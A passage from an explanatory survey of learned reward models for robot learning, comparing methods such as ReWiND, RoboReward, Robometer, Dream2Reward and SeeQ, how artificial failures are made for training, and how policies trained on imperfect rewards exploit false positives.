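| How it fails | Irrelevant changes outweigh success, or the right objects are enough for a high score | Scores rise regardless of quality, or change with the scene and prompt | Code omits or misinterprets part of the request, or reads wrong values |

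In a simulator, reward code is usually the best of the three methods, because the variables are exact and a programmer can correct the code. For an instruction like "tidy the bench" on a real workbench, code would have few variables to read, and CLIP would have to distinguish a tidy bench from an untidy one when both pictures contain the same tools. Questioning a vision-language model takes the least preparation there, but its scores are noisy and inconsistent, which is a main reason researchers such as Liang and colleagues fine-tune these models to give rewards.

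## Making failed examples so that the model attends to the instruction

Fine-tuning a vision-language model to give rewards requires examples of both success and failure, but robot datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, the largest shared collection that these projects draw on, holds about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and nearly all of them are demonstrations in which the robot carried out the instruction.

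A reward model trained only on successes can label everything a success, as AGILE's could without its buffer. Predicting progress is only slightly harder, because the model can track the arm's approach, grasp and release without using the instruction. This becomes a problem when a policy in training competently performs a task other than the one instructed.

Chen and colleagues measured how much rewards depend on the instruction. They scored videos of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions, normalised the scores, and calculated the share that fell on the right instruction, which would be 0.05 by chance. Their method, TOPReward, uses a model with no reward training and reached 0.420. Robometer-4B, which Liang and colleagues had trained to give rewards, reached 0.149. So a model can learn to estimate progress well from robot videos and still depend only weakly on the instruction.

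Real failures take robot time to collect and human time to label. It takes less time to turn successes into failures, as LOReL did by swapping the first and last images of an episode.

### Playing a success backwards

Suppose a video shows a robot reaching for a cup and picking it up. If the video stops just after the fingers close and then runs backwards for a moment, the robot seems to take hold of the cup and drop it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, used this trick to train a reward model that takes an instruction and the frames so far, and estimates progress from 0 to 1. For a video with T frames, the training targets are:

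- t/T at frame t, if the video has its own instruction
- 0 at every frame, if the instruction belongs to a different video
- for a rewound video, the usual rising targets up to a randomly chosen frame i, then (i − t)/T at t frames after the turn

The loss is the squared difference between the model's estimate and the target. For example, if a 100-frame video plays forwards to frame 60 and then backwards for 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40.

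The mismatched pairs force the model to use the instruction, and the rewound videos teach it that progress can go down. ReWiND also gives the model position information for the first frame only, because if the model had it for every frame, it could estimate progress by counting.

Some rewound videos show physically impossible events, such as water flowing back up into a jug. The researchers argue that these do no harm because no policy will ever produce them. A bigger limitation is that every frame still comes from a success, so the videos never show the cup tipping over or the robot picking up the bowl next to it.

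In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, ReWiND learned from five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. Policies then trained on eight new tasks with its rewards and reached a success rate of 79%, about twice the rate reached with the best competing reward model. Policies trained with only a bonus for success almost never succeeded.

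On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the strongest competitor from the simulation, average success rose only from 8% to 10%. However, a person reset the scene after each attempt and told the system when the robot had succeeded, which earned the policy a bonus. The reward model therefore guided the robot during each attempt but didn't have to detect success.

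The researchers also tested whether rewinding helps the model judge real failures. They collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 new simulated tasks from policies at different stages of training. The rank correlation between the model's rewards and the attempts' true order was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for a model trained without rewinding. This is fairly direct evidence that artificial failures can help with real ones, although there were only six attempts per task. Removing demonstrations from the robot's own environment had an even larger effect, lowering the correlation to 0.18.

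### Rewriting the command for one video

*RoboReward* creates most of its failed examples by pairing the same video with a different command. In the paper's example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on a stove is a success when the command describes that task, but a failure when the command is "clean the pot on the stove".

The pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
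2. Using this description, GPT-5 mini plans commands that the video would satisfy to different degrees, with one for each score from 1 to 4.
3. A small language model, Qwen3, writes the commands one at a time. Each must start with a verb, mention only visible things and stay under 25 words.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands against the video and the scores. If they are inconsistent, the pipeline tries again.

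The scores follow a five-level rubric that considers only the final state. The examples for scores 2 and 4 below are invented.

| Score | Final state | Command for the pepper video |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No success | No relevant change | "Clean the pot on the stove" |
| 2: Minimal progress | A small but insufficient change | "Put all five vegetables in the pot" |
| 3: Partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | "Place pepper in the shelf" |
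| 4: Near completion | One minor requirement unmet | "Put the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up" |
| 5: Perfect completion | All requirements met | The original command |

(The paper describes the shelf command as partial progress without giving a number. It fits score 3 because the pepper is the right object but ended up in the wrong place.)

A model that ignores the command has to give all five pairings the same score. The best such score is 3, which is wrong by 1.2 points on average, so a model can only do better by using the command.

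Conversely, a model could ignore the video and learn that fussy commands tend to get low scores. To help prevent this, the prompt specifies that new commands should match the original in style and complexity.

The pipeline also creates failures by clipping, which keeps the original command but ends the video early, for instance while the pepper is still in the air. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too, because a clip may end after the pepper has landed in the pot, when the arm is only moving away.

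The dataset also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies on tasks they choose and score the results. The dataset has 54,135 examples, 45,072 of them for training. The researchers used these to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Results on the benchmark

To test reward models, the researchers set aside examples whose task descriptions didn't appear in training. One person checked each example, and the researchers discarded any whose score the video didn't justify. The resulting benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes. Its main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one.

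The researchers tested 22 models, including their own two. These were some of the results as of January 2026:

| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
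| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first, but its accuracy varied a lot between subsets. Its error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

GPT-5 mini's second place may be inflated, because the same model planned and checked the artificial failures. The person who verified each example also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the score. This probably doesn't fully explain the ranking, because GPT-5 mini also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the scores.

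The overall figure also barely measures performance on real failures, because it weights 23 subsets equally and every failure in 22 of them is artificial. The remaining subset, RoboArena, provides over a third of the episodes but counts for only 1/23 of the average.

A newer result shows why this matters. In *Robo2Process* (2026), further training, partly on questions about contact, motion and the current step of a task, cut the 8B model's overall error from 0.665 to 0.426. On RoboArena, however, the error rose slightly, from 0.996 to 1.018. (The starting figure doesn't match the 0.768 in *RoboReward*, so the two tests may have differed in some way.)

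*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several general models released since January on the simpler question of whether an attempt succeeded. On 268 attempts by one type of robot arm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% (guessing gives 50%), even though it received only four frames per attempt.

### Training without the artificial failures

To find out what the artificial failures contribute, the RoboReward researchers trained the 4B model without some or all of them. The first row shows the same model before any reward training.

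| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Everything except clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without artificial failures made the model much worse overall than it was before training, probably because every example from Open X-Embodiment then had a score of 5, so the model learned to give high scores to anything that looked like a demonstration. Adding rewritten commands fixed most of this, but the model needed the clipped videos as well to become better than it was before training.

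Artificial failures helped little on RoboArena (second column), where the model scored 0.806 with them and 0.797 without them. Its training data already included real failures from RoboArena.

The large improvement in the first column therefore comes almost entirely from tests on artificial failures, which the same pipeline produced. It shows that the model learned to apply the rubric to new tasks and other robots, but not that it can recognise the mistakes those robots really make. A better test would use real failures from a type of robot for which the model had seen only artificial failures in training.

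### Two tasks on a real robot

The robot experiment in *RoboReward* comes close to such a test. It used a WidowX arm, which appears in the training data only in successes and the artificial failures made from them. The real failures in RoboArena came from a Franka arm.

The researchers started with a policy that rarely succeeded and improved it by reinforcement learning, with one reward at the end of each attempt. They then ran 20 trials per task.

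| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull a drawer out |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the human rewards is uncertain. On the drawer task, the difference is two trials. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, is clearer, at least on the monkey task. But the researchers didn't train a policy with a reward model that lacked the artificial failures, so the real failures from the other arm may explain some of the advantage.

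A reward model has to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and Gemini got this wrong in two attempts at opening a drawer, although it recognised the objects and the purpose of the movement. In one, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave it 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked for a description of the video, Gemini described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. In the other, the drawer did open, but Gemini gave it only 2 out of 5.

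### How well artificial failures stand in for real ones

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, argue that methods like rewinding miss many of the mistakes robots plausibly make. They compared four other sources of failures:

- a person guiding the robot arm through a mistake by hand
- a policy's own failed attempts
- videos of people failing at the task with their hands
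- simulated failures, made by taking one real success and having the arm miss its grip, let go early or stop halfway

They adapted Robometer with a few failures from each source and used it to train policies for three tasks on a real robot. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average but took the most work, and the easier sources were competitive.

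This supports collecting some realistic failures, but it doesn't show that they are better than rewound videos or rewritten commands, which the experiment didn't include. The simulated failures are also artificial, but a simulator computes the consequences, so a cup that the arm releases too early falls.

More failures didn't always help. Adding ten of the policy's own attempts per task improved the reward model, but adding 20 made it worse than adding none. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also trained for longer when they had more data, so they couldn't tell whether the extra attempts or the longer training caused the decline.

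There is some evidence that artificial failures can be more useful than real ones. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studied world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes certain actions. These models tend to predict outcomes that are too good for actions that lead to failure. One model was trained on 140 new failures by a policy, and another on 140 failures made by replaying an attempt and changing the actions partway through. On average, the first model scored successful actions 0.014 higher than failed ones, and the second scored them 0.124 higher.

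This may be because an altered replay matches the original until something goes wrong, which makes the mistake easier to identify. But the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, and the result comes from a world model, so it may not hold for reward models.

Artificial failures can also have wrong labels. Chen used clipped videos and mismatched instructions to train RoboJev, but gave them half weight, partly because a clipped video might still satisfy a short instruction. RoboJev did no better than its starting model on robots and laboratories absent from its robot training. Chen changed many things at once, though, so the artificial failures may not be the cause.

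### The right action on the wrong object

Rewritten commands should at least teach a model which object an instruction refers to. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticHack* with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. On a scale from 0 to 1, RoboReward 8B's average score was 0.95 both for attempts that opened the middle drawer and for those that opened the wrong one. The average over all attempts was 0.79.

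RoboReward's pipeline may not produce enough examples of this mistake. A model can easily reject "clean the pot on the stove", because nothing in the video looks like cleaning. Rejecting "put the tomato in the pot" is harder, since the robot does put a vegetable in the pot. For scores 3 and 4, the prompt requires the command to keep the original object and forbids changing "cabinet" to "upper cabinet door". A command that changes the object could still appear with a score of 1 or 2, but no rule requires one.

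Robometer had a similar problem. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the model still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. They recommend training on failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene. The rewriting pipeline could produce these from existing videos if a second suitable object is in view.

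### Learning from successes alone

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for failed examples by training a model to predict how a scene should change when a task is going well. The model learns from successful robot demonstrations and videos of people working with their hands. It takes the instruction and four recent frames, and predicts what the scene should look like half a second later. The reward depends on how closely the actual change matches the prediction.

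Both changes are differences between lists of numbers that represent images, so each has a direction and a length. Let θ be the angle between them, and let m be the shorter length divided by the longer one. The reward is

R = m cos θ − 0.3(1 − m),

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A change that matches the prediction exactly earns 1. One in the right direction but twice as large earns 0.35, and one only a tenth as large earns −0.17, so the robot loses reward if it stalls. A change of the right size in the opposite direction earns −1.

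This can catch mistakes that a progress score might miss. If the robot drops an object near its destination, the image may still resemble a late stage of the task, but the object has moved in the wrong way.

On 400 real-robot recordings, Dream2Reward gave a randomly chosen success a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure about 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. This test may have been too easy, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a policy. A model could do well by distinguishing human control from the policy's movements.

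A test on RoboArena avoids this problem because all its attempts come from policies. In attempts that people rated 1 or 2, Dream2Reward gave below-neutral rewards to 74.5% of the steps, compared with 41.3% for Robometer.

The researchers also used the rewards to improve policies for four tasks on a real robot, such as putting a cucumber on a plate. The policies succeeded in 69 of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 56 with Robometer and 34 with imitation alone. Dream2Reward did best on every task, but its overall lead over Robometer could be due to chance.

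A model that learns only from successes may not use the instruction. If a scene always appears with the same task in training, the model can predict the next change from the images alone. In the test on 400 recordings, removing the instruction lowered the 95% figure to 80%, so the model does use the instruction but can detect many failures without it. The researchers didn't compare Dream2Reward with RoboReward or ReWiND, or test it on attempts where the robot opens the wrong drawer.

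## Scoring progress and comparing attempts

The labels a reward model needs depend on what it outputs. RoboReward scores a finished attempt from 1 to 5, ReWiND estimates progress at every frame, and Dream2Reward judges whether the latest change was progress. The table broadly follows the survey by Zhang and colleagues but leaves out reward code. The example is a robot that has to put a marker in a pen holder.

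| Output | Example | Labels it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The marker is in the holder, with 90% probability | A yes or no for each attempt | How close a failed attempt came |
| Progress | The task is 60% complete | A number for every frame, including those where something goes wrong | Little, if the numbers mean the same in every attempt |
| Change in progress | The last movement added 5% | A judgement of two moments in one attempt | Total progress, unless one adds up the changes and their errors |
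| Ranking | The second attempt is better than the first | A choice between two attempts | How much better it is |

A progress score is the most direct guide for an agent in training, because it can rise long before the task succeeds. Its labels are also the hardest to produce. Scoring every frame by hand is slow and subjective, so the most common automatic method labels each frame by its position in time. ReWiND, for example, labels frame t of a T-frame video as t/T.

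### Why elapsed time is a poor label

Suppose the robot takes 20 seconds to put the marker in the holder, and drops it halfway through. The last column shows labels a careful person might choose.

| Time | Event | Label from elapsed time | Sensible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | The robot picks up the marker | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 9 s | It holds the marker above the holder | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 10 s | It drops the marker on the table | 0.50 | 0.1 |
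| 15 s | It picks the marker up again | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 20 s | The marker is in the holder | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The time label goes up as the marker falls. It also gives picking up the marker two very different values. If the robot had stopped after 10 seconds, the drop would have had a label of 1, so the rule works only for successful attempts. Even successful attempts don't advance at a steady rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that careful alignment can take a long time with little visible progress, while completing a major step can add a lot at once.

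Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, replaced the clock with two kinds of annotation. People mark where each subtask ends, and which stretches within it go badly. A fixed rule then turns these marks into a progress curve:

P = (k + p) / K,

where K is the number of subtasks, k is the number already completed, and p is progress on the current one, from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot is assembling a model airplane in nine subtasks, has finished six, and has a screw halfway in. Its progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, p falls to 0 and progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The robot loses its credit for the screw but keeps its credit for the wing. Annotators needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes when they scored progress directly. Reviewers also accepted more of the annotations without changes (90% against 76%).

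These labels improved Robometer, whose usual labels are based on elapsed time. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it once with its original labels and once with theirs, then measured how often it scored a well-executed moment higher than a badly executed one from the same subtask in another attempt. Guessing would give 50%. The new labels raised the figure from 63.9% to 83.8% for the airplane and from 76.0% to 87.0% for a toy car.

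### Robometer's scores and comparisons

Robometer (Liang et al.) keeps the time labels for successful demonstrations and adds comparisons between attempts, because a failed attempt is hard to score frame by frame but easy to rank below a success.

Robometer is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model that processes text and video as one sequence of tokens. In training, the sequence contains an instruction and two videos. Liang and colleagues insert a progress token after every frame of the first video and one preference token at the end of the sequence. Each token can draw only on what comes before it, so the third progress token has access to the instruction and the first three frames, while the preference token has access to both videos. Small networks convert the model's internal state at these tokens into scores. Every video has eight frames, so the model can't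 use length as a clue to quality.

The total loss is the sum of three losses:

- **Progress.** The model spreads its probability over ten ranges between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when most of it falls near the label. The average of this distribution is the progress score.
- **Success.** At each frame of the first video, the model estimates the probability that the task is complete. Frames just before completion are ambiguous, so training skips them.
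- **Preference.** The model estimates the probability that the first video is the better one, with the same cross-entropy loss as in AGILE.

At run time, the robot gets its reward from the progress score, and the preference output is optional. Training on comparisons can therefore improve the reward only by changing the network that produces both outputs. For a failed attempt without a score, training skips the progress loss.

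The pairs of videos come from three sources:

- **Different outcomes.** Both videos have the same instruction, but one shows a success and the other a failure, or one has a higher score for partial completion.
- **Different tasks.** One video carries out the instruction and the other shows something else, with a progress label of 0. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, which stops the model from relying on differences between laboratories.
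- **Rewinding.** One clip runs forwards and the other is the same clip partly or wholly reversed, as in ReWiND.

A common alternative is to score each video separately and use the difference between the scores as the preference. That version did much worse at ranking attempts in new scenes, at 0.33 against 0.64 on the scale from −1 to 1 described earlier. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model being able to compare the videos directly when it processes them together.

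The training set, RBM-1M, has 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. That total counts each description and camera view of the same recording separately. For instance, 34,098 long recordings from one two-armed robot count as 216,911 trajectories, because each step has its own description. About 13% of the trajectories come from datasets that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those trajectories are simulated. Real failures are therefore a small part of Robometer's training data.

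Many recordings also continue after the task is finished, while the operator moves the arm away. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source and set a typical end point, which took about two minutes per source. When a source's end points varied too much, they used its data only for comparisons.

### Scoring every video against every instruction

A progress score can look convincing on a successful video even if the model ignores the instruction. To check for this, Liang and colleagues scored successful videos of different tasks under every instruction. The results form a grid, with videos along one side and instructions along the other in the same order, so the correct pairs lie on the diagonal. If the model ignores the instruction, each video gets the same score under all of them and the diagonal doesn't stand out. If scores are high on the diagonal and low everywhere else,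 the model is rewarding the robot for doing the task it was given.

Robometer had the strongest diagonal of the models in this comparison, but it did much worse than TOPReward in the TOPReward paper's version of the test. The two tests used different videos. The TOPReward paper also used a measure, the share of the total score that falls on the correct instruction, that can be low when there are many instructions, even if the model always picks the right one. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to the correct instruction and 0.1 to each of the 19 others has a share of only 0.32.

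Robometer's preference output, which picks which of two videos matches an instruction, is less accurate when both videos show the same task. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it was right 97.6% of the time when the videos showed different tasks and 82.5% of the time when they showed the same task but differed in quality. Neither test covers the right action on the wrong object, a mistake that Robometer misjudged in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment.

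### Ranking attempts in new scenes

Robometer scored 0.64 at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts in videos from unseen scenes. The best competing model, the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, scored 0.50. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order and RoboReward 75%. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's training set, so part of the difference comes from the data.

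Liang and colleagues also trained versions of Robometer without some of its parts:

| Training | Correlation of progress with time | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between final rewards for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

With progress labels only, the model gave failed attempts almost as much final reward as successful ones. Comparisons helped a great deal even before the training data included any real failures, and adding failures helped again. The first column hardly changes, so a high correlation with time says little about whether a reward model can recognise failure. (The correlation did vary more between datasets. With progress labels only, it fell to 0.20 on one set of videos of a two-armed robot.)

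Rewinding was the most useful source of pairs. The ranking score fell to 0.48 without it, to 0.56 without pairs of different tasks, and to 0.59 without pairs that differed in quality.

Better progress labels may be an alternative to comparisons. Cao and colleagues pretrained a model, Grana, on 200 tasks with their annotated progress curves, then fine-tuned it on RBM-1M using progress labels alone. It scored 0.688 on the same ranking test, slightly above the 0.655 that an earlier version of the Robometer paper reported. Without the pretraining it scored 0.529, so the annotated curves probably account for much of the result. However, Grana did worse than Robometer on the largest of the six sets of videos. On 50 unseen tasks from Cao and colleagues, Grana's typical error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.227 for a version of Robometer. Grana had some advantage there because the tests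 used the same kind of annotated curve as its training.

### Full reward for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues then used the models to train a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. An existing general policy, π₀, succeeded 20% of the time. They left π₀ unchanged and trained a second, smaller policy to steer it by choosing the random noise from which π₀ generates movements.

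The reward model gave a reward at each step and ended the attempt when it detected success, so people only had to put the objects back. At each step before success, the reward was the progress score minus one, so the robot couldn't build up a positive total by hovering near the goal.

After about 40 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%) with Robometer and 11 of 20 (55%) with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot handled the wrong object. During training, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success detections were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. A false success rewards the wrong behaviour and also ends the attempt before the robot can reach the bowl.

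The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which its developers trained to score attempts after they end. This experiment used it to score throughout each attempt, which creates many more opportunities for a mistaken 5. However, an agent that learns without supervision needs a signal during the attempt, and Robometer has a separate output for it.

In a longer task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. A vision-language model split the task into these two stages, and the reward model determined when to move on to the second. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The base policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often classified this as success. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

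The same scores can be used to detect failures while a robot is still working. Liang and colleagues flagged an attempt as failing when its progress score fell steadily over a few frames. They tested this on 100 attempts across seven tasks, including 70 failures. Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. On average across the tasks, Robometer caught 77% of failures but correctly passed only 70% of successes, a false alarm rate that would be a nuisance in daily use. Towel folding was especially difficult, with 54% of failures caught and 56% of successes passed.

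### Judging actions by the current subtask

Robometer's score covers what has happened so far, while a value function estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes a particular action. The robot can therefore use a value function to choose between actions before it moves.

This is difficult in long tasks because the reward is so far away. Suppose success is worth 1 and each second of delay multiplies that by 0.95. If a task will take another 90 seconds, an action that saves one second raises its value from 0.0099 to 0.0104. A learned estimate is unlikely to be accurate enough to show that difference. The difference is larger for a subtask. If the robot will finish its current subtask in 10 seconds, saving one second raises the subtask's value from 0.60 to 0.63.

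*SEEQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a value function for the current subtask. SeeQ takes the camera images, the overall instruction and a possible action. It first describes the current subtask in words, then estimates the action's value for that subtask. It needs the overall instruction because the images alone may not show which subtask comes next.

SeeQ has no learned reward model. Its training reward is 1 when an annotated subtask ends and 0 otherwise. For an action lasting H steps, the training target is

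y = R + γᴴ · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the discounted reward during the action, s′ is the state afterwards, and the maximum covers eight actions that an existing policy proposes in s′. Learning from later estimates in this way lets SeeQ value actions better than those in its data, but it also passes errors back from one estimate to the next. SeeQ drops the second term when the subtask ends, so errors can't accumulate over the whole task.

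Singh and colleagues trained SeeQ on about 40,000 recordings of two-armed robots and then fine-tuned it for each of four tasks. During a task, the existing policy proposes eight actions every half second, SeeQ scores them, and the robot starts on the highest-scoring one. Each result below is the number of successes in 24 trials.

| Task | Existing policy | With SeeQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a shirt | 10 | 22 |
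| Seal a food container | 10 | 15 |
| Pack groceries into two boxes | 9 | 17 |
| Take apart blocks and sort them | 5 | 10 |

Average success rose from 35.4% to 66.7%. The five-trial gains on the container and the blocks could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is too large to be. For the groceries and the blocks, SeeQ identified subtasks by itself, but a person told the underlying policy when to move to the next one.

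Value functions for the whole task barely helped, producing 12 successes with the shirt and 9 with the groceries under the same learning method. Generating the subtask in words also improved results. On the shirt task, the full version of SeeQ succeeded 22 times. It succeeded 15 times when it learned to predict the subtask but didn't use the prediction in its estimate, and 8 times without any subtask prediction.

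Because the horizon is short, a robot that knocks over one item while packing another may make the next subtask harder without lowering the value of the current one. If SeeQ identifies the wrong subtask, it will favour the wrong actions.

Dividing a task into subtasks also helps general models estimate progress. Cao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to track the assembly of a toy car in ten subtasks. Its typical error was about 1.6 subtasks when it estimated overall progress directly, but about 0.5 when it first picked the current subtask from a list and then estimated progress on that subtask. After training on 15 annotated attempts, Grana reached an error of 0.4 and took 0.16 seconds per estimate, compared with 42 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. But somebody has to supply the list of subtasks. Robometer doesn't need a list, but its scores also depend on how detailed the instruction is.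 During a successful attempt, its progress score stalled or fell with the instruction "Make coffee", but rose steadily with a longer instruction that spelled out the steps.

### What long tasks demand of memory

A single image doesn't always show how much of a task is done. If the instruction is to put a toy in a drawer, closing the empty drawer produces the same final image as closing it with the toy inside. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a robot has to move several objects, picking up the second may look just like picking up the first. A reward model needs information about what happened earlier to distinguish these cases.

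Eight evenly spaced frames from a five-minute attempt would be about 43 seconds apart, and the moment when the toy went into the drawer could easily fall between two of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has limited memory for specific events in very long tasks.

In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with a recurrent memory, a list of numbers that the model updates as the video plays. To make the model use this memory, they cut successful demonstrations into segments and swapped two neighbouring ones. For example, a robot that opened a drawer, placed a toy inside and closed the drawer might now appear to close the drawer before placing the toy. They set the target progress to 0 from the first misplaced segment onwards.

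On 180 new demonstrations, RoboLongR scored the original above the reordered version 90% of the time, compared with 55% for ReWiND. The test resembles RoboLongR's training, which gives it an advantage. But the cuts themselves don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers replaced a segment with the matching one from another demonstration, which leaves the order intact, the average score barely changed.

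Policies trained with RoboLongR also did better on four tasks with a real robot, succeeding in 23 of 40 trials, compared with 10 of 40 for ReWiND. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from memory. In simulation, average success on 18 long tasks was 31.8%, falling to 28.9% without the recurrent memory and to 24.3% without the swapped segments. The full system also corrected its reward model during training, after repeated failures that had scored highly, which was an advantage ReWiND lacked.

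Swapping segments also treats the demonstrated order as the only correct one. That works for the drawer but not for setting a table, where the fork can go down before or after the plate. A model trained this way may penalise a good attempt, or one in which the robot makes a mistake and then recovers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs a compact record of which subgoals the robot has completed, which remain, and which it has undone. Grana comes closest to keeping such a record because it counts completed subtasks, but its formula assumes that they stay completed. If a robot assembling an airplane knocks off the wing while tightening a screw, attaching the wing still counts as completed unless the model selects that subtask again. SeeQ estimates values from current images alone, and Singh and colleagues suggest adding past frames to help it identify the subtask.

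## Training a policy on the learned reward, and how its errors are exploited

How much a reward model's mistakes matter depends on how training uses its scores. Each of the five common uses is sensitive to a different kind of mistake.

| Use of the score | What it does | Most harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| At each step | Reinforces the latest actions | A high score in a state where the robot can linger |
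| At the end | Reinforces the whole attempt | Full marks for a failure |
| As a stop signal | Ends the attempt, often with a bonus | Stopping before the task is done |
| As a filter on data | Selects attempts for the policy to imitate | Letting failures through |
| As a cost for a planner | Ranks predicted outcomes before the robot moves | A high score for an outcome unlike anything in the reward model's training data |

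Large models are often too slow to score every step. *Large Reward Models* (2026) queries its model once every K steps and reuses the score until the next query, so one wrong score counts K times.

A score given at the end of an episode needs to reflect whether the robot got the last detail right. In an example from *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and training on such scores would not teach the robot to let go.

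Robometer's stop signal ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues tested it on a robot that had to open the middle drawer, it fired on 73% of successful attempts and on 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

A filter can reject some successful attempts as long as enough others remain. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so the system kept an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

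Zhang and colleagues point out that, besides judging the final state correctly, a score used for planning must change smoothly enough to guide the choice between actions and require little enough computation to evaluate many candidates.

In reinforcement learning, false positives generally do more harm than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested this by flipping a known proportion of correct rewards, and found that rewarding failures hurt learning more than withholding rewards for successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that agents trained on simulated rewards with false positives did worse than an agent that got no reward for following instructions.

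### Why early rewards are the least reliable

Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the reward model rewards 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail. The model rewards 45 of the successes and 95 of the failures, so only 45 of the 140 rewards, or 32%, are for successes.

If the policy succeeds half the time, the same model rewards 450 successes and 50 failures, so 90% of its rewards go to actual successes. The reward model is equally good in both cases, but its rewards are least reliable at the start of training, when there are the most failures to misjudge.

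Rejecting failures therefore helps far more than catching the last few successes. At a 5% success rate, accepting 95% of successes instead of 90% raises the share of rewards that go to real successes only from 32% to 33%. Accepting 1% of failures instead of 10% raises it from 32% to 83%.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using success judgements from an unmodified Qwen3-VL model. The model often classified the attempt as a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

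Their remedy was to have a second model rewrite the instruction that the reward model receives, and to keep a new version only if it improved the judgements on a few demonstrations. The objective gave false positives 100 times as much weight as false negatives. On a task of moving a can, the rewriting cut the share of unfinished clips that the model accepted from 26.1% to 0%, but it also cut the share of finished clips accepted from 100% to 68.8%. (These figures come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they are probably optimistic.)

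Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better despite the missed successes. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was about 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to that of a policy trained with a hand-defined test of success. Some of the best instructions were wrong. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it that way.

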